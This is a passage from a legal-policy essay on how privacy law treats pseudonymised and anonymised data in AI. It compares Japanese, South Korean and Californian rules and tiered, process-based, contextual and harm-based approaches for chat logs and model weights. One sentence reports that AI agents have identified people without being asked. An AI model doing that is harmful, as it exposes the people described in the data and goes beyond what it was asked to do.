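| South Korea: pseudonymised information | Can use and share it for statistics, scientific research and public-interest archives without consent | Keep the key separate, keep records, and stop and delete if someone becomes identifiable |

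Under Japan's general privacy law, the hospital could analyse a pseudonymously processed version of its 60,000 records itself or hire a contractor to do so, but it could not give that version to an independent developer. In South Korea, it could share such a version if the developer's work counts as scientific research, which may include industrial research. If the developer wanted to add a second hospital's records about the same patients, only an officially designated institution could combine the two datasets. This restriction addresses linkage directly, and it would be a serious obstacle for companies that train general models on all the data they can find.

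California regulates onward transfer by requiring each holder to contractually bind the next not to re-identify the data. A separate provision bans the re-identification of patient data de-identified under HIPAA, with a few exceptions. The contract requirement has a weakness that the EDPB sees in all contractual bans. After four or five sales, the people described in the data have no contract with anyone, and the first seller may not know who has a copy.

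### Where grades work and where they don't

Chat logs suit a graded law fairly well, because each step of a system like Anthropic's Clio produces something less revealing. The raw chats would belong in the top grade and most short summaries in the middle one. Cluster descriptions might reach the bottom grade, if no one can plant chats that make the descriptions expose a person. Since each step down would reduce the provider's duties, it would have a reason to delete raw text early and work with summaries. A yes-or-no test gives it less reason, because the summaries are still personal data as long as the provider can match them to an account.

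A middle grade would take some rights away from users. Suppose a woman asks a provider to erase her conversations, and the provider has a pseudonymised copy for research. If that copy fell in the middle grade, the provider might not have to look for her in it. Schwartz and Solove would drop such rights because honouring them requires identifying the person, but that reason does not hold if the provider still has the original logs and can find her in seconds. A better rule would remove the right only for holders that cannot identify her without collecting more information, as Article 11 does.

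Grades work less well for model weights. The same model may reproduce a politician's birthday for anyone who asks, a caretaker's for someone who tries hard, and nothing about most people in the training data. If the most exposed person determines the grade, nearly every large model ends up at the top, as under the EDPB's test. If the average determines it, the grade doesn't reflect the caretaker's exposure. A middle grade would still have the advantage of imposing duties a developer can perform. A developer can secure the weights, test them and disclose where the training data came from, but cannot correct a single entry in a list of weights.

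Critics of tiers also expect companies to do the minimum that earns a lower grade, such as only removing names. The laws in the table address this by banning re-identification, and South Korea's 2020 reform added fines of up to 3% of turnover for deliberate violations. These bans are designed for deliberate attempts, but AI agents have identified people without being asked to. South Korea's duty to stop and delete covers such accidental identification, but only if someone notices it.

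### Judging the process instead of the result

In *Anonymization and Risk* (2016), Ira Rubinstein and Woodrow Hartzog argued for judging the precautions taken when data is released, rather than the state of the data itself. They observed that experts had spent years disputing whether anonymisation works, each side citing successful or failed attacks. They compared this with data security law, which requires companies to take reasonable precautions in view of the risk rather than achieve perfect security. A law on releasing data could apply the same standard, based on the volume and sensitivity of the data, who receives it and for what use, how the holder has treated it, who can access it, and what people agreed to or expected.

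Anthropic's release of interview transcripts shows how such a process rule would work. Under the GDPR's definition, the question is whether a given transcript identifies someone. A regulator applying a process rule would instead ask whether Anthropic had tried to trace a sample with a web-searching model before publication, which would have cost very little, and why it put the transcripts on the open web rather than giving access on request. The regulator could check the answers without knowing any participant's name.

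For model weights, reasonable steps might include removing duplicates from the training data, inserting canaries and reporting the smallest leak that a test could have detected. A developer that skipped these steps would be at fault even if nobody had yet extracted any data. This approach suits the technology because nobody can prove that a model doesn't leak.

One objection is that a careful process can still expose someone. If a developer follows every step and its model still recites a patient's diagnosis, the developer is not at fault under a pure process rule, and the patient has no claim. Companies may also produce impressive documents that change little. Rubinstein and Hartzog's comparison to security law suggests a partial reply, because security duties can exist alongside other protections. The GDPR requires security in proportion to the risk, and it also gives people rights that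 do not depend on whether the company was careless. Process duties could apply to arguably anonymous data, where no duty applies now, without replacing anyone's rights over clearly personal data.

### Judging the flow or the harm

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004 and developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010), starts from the idea that people care more about information flowing appropriately than about secrecy. She judges a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness but not to tell the patient's employer.

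This theory describes the trouble with chat logs better than identifiability does. When the vet mentions her daughter's epilepsy to get advice, the provider receives the daughter's health information in order to answer. Training a public model on the chat changes both the terms on which that information was shared and who might receive it. The theory also explains why a caretaker may object to a model that reveals her birthday from a club newsletter, since the newsletter was meant for the club even though it was never secret.

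Regulators would find the theory hard to apply. People have had only a few years to form expectations about chatbots, compared with decades for doctors, and a company can influence what its users expect through its terms of service. Still, authorities already consider what people could reasonably expect when a company relies on legitimate interests, and the Commission's proposal mentions people's relationship with the company as a factor in AI training. The theory can therefore guide decisions about how personal data is used, but using it to decide what the law covers would leave the law's scope uncertain.

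In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove argues against special rules for categories of sensitive data, such as health or religion. Algorithms can infer these details from ordinary data, so nearly all data becomes sensitive, much as nearly all data becomes personal in Purtova's account. He thinks the law should instead respond to how data is used and the harm or risk that use creates. His argument is about sensitive data, but the reasoning also applies to the definition of personal data.

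A rule based on harm would easily cover the case of the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. The answer could damage him whether or not the model's weights contain anything about him, so nobody would need to settle what the weights contain before making the company stop the false answer. Such a rule could also cover harms that don't depend on identifying anyone. If an insurer used chat statistics to raise prices for everyone in a district where people often ask about a certain illness, the residents would be worse off even if the statistics were completely anonymous.

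But harm is often hard to see. A job applicant who never hears back does not know that a recruiter's software inferred an illness from old forum posts, and a court may not accept a lost chance as damage. The right of access helps people find out that such data exists before they can prove it harmed them. Solove would count risk as well as past harm, so that a company must assess and limit a dangerous use in advance. That would help the applicant only if the company reports its own risks honestly or a regulator checks. A regulator with too few staff to enforce today's definition would also have to judge every use separately.
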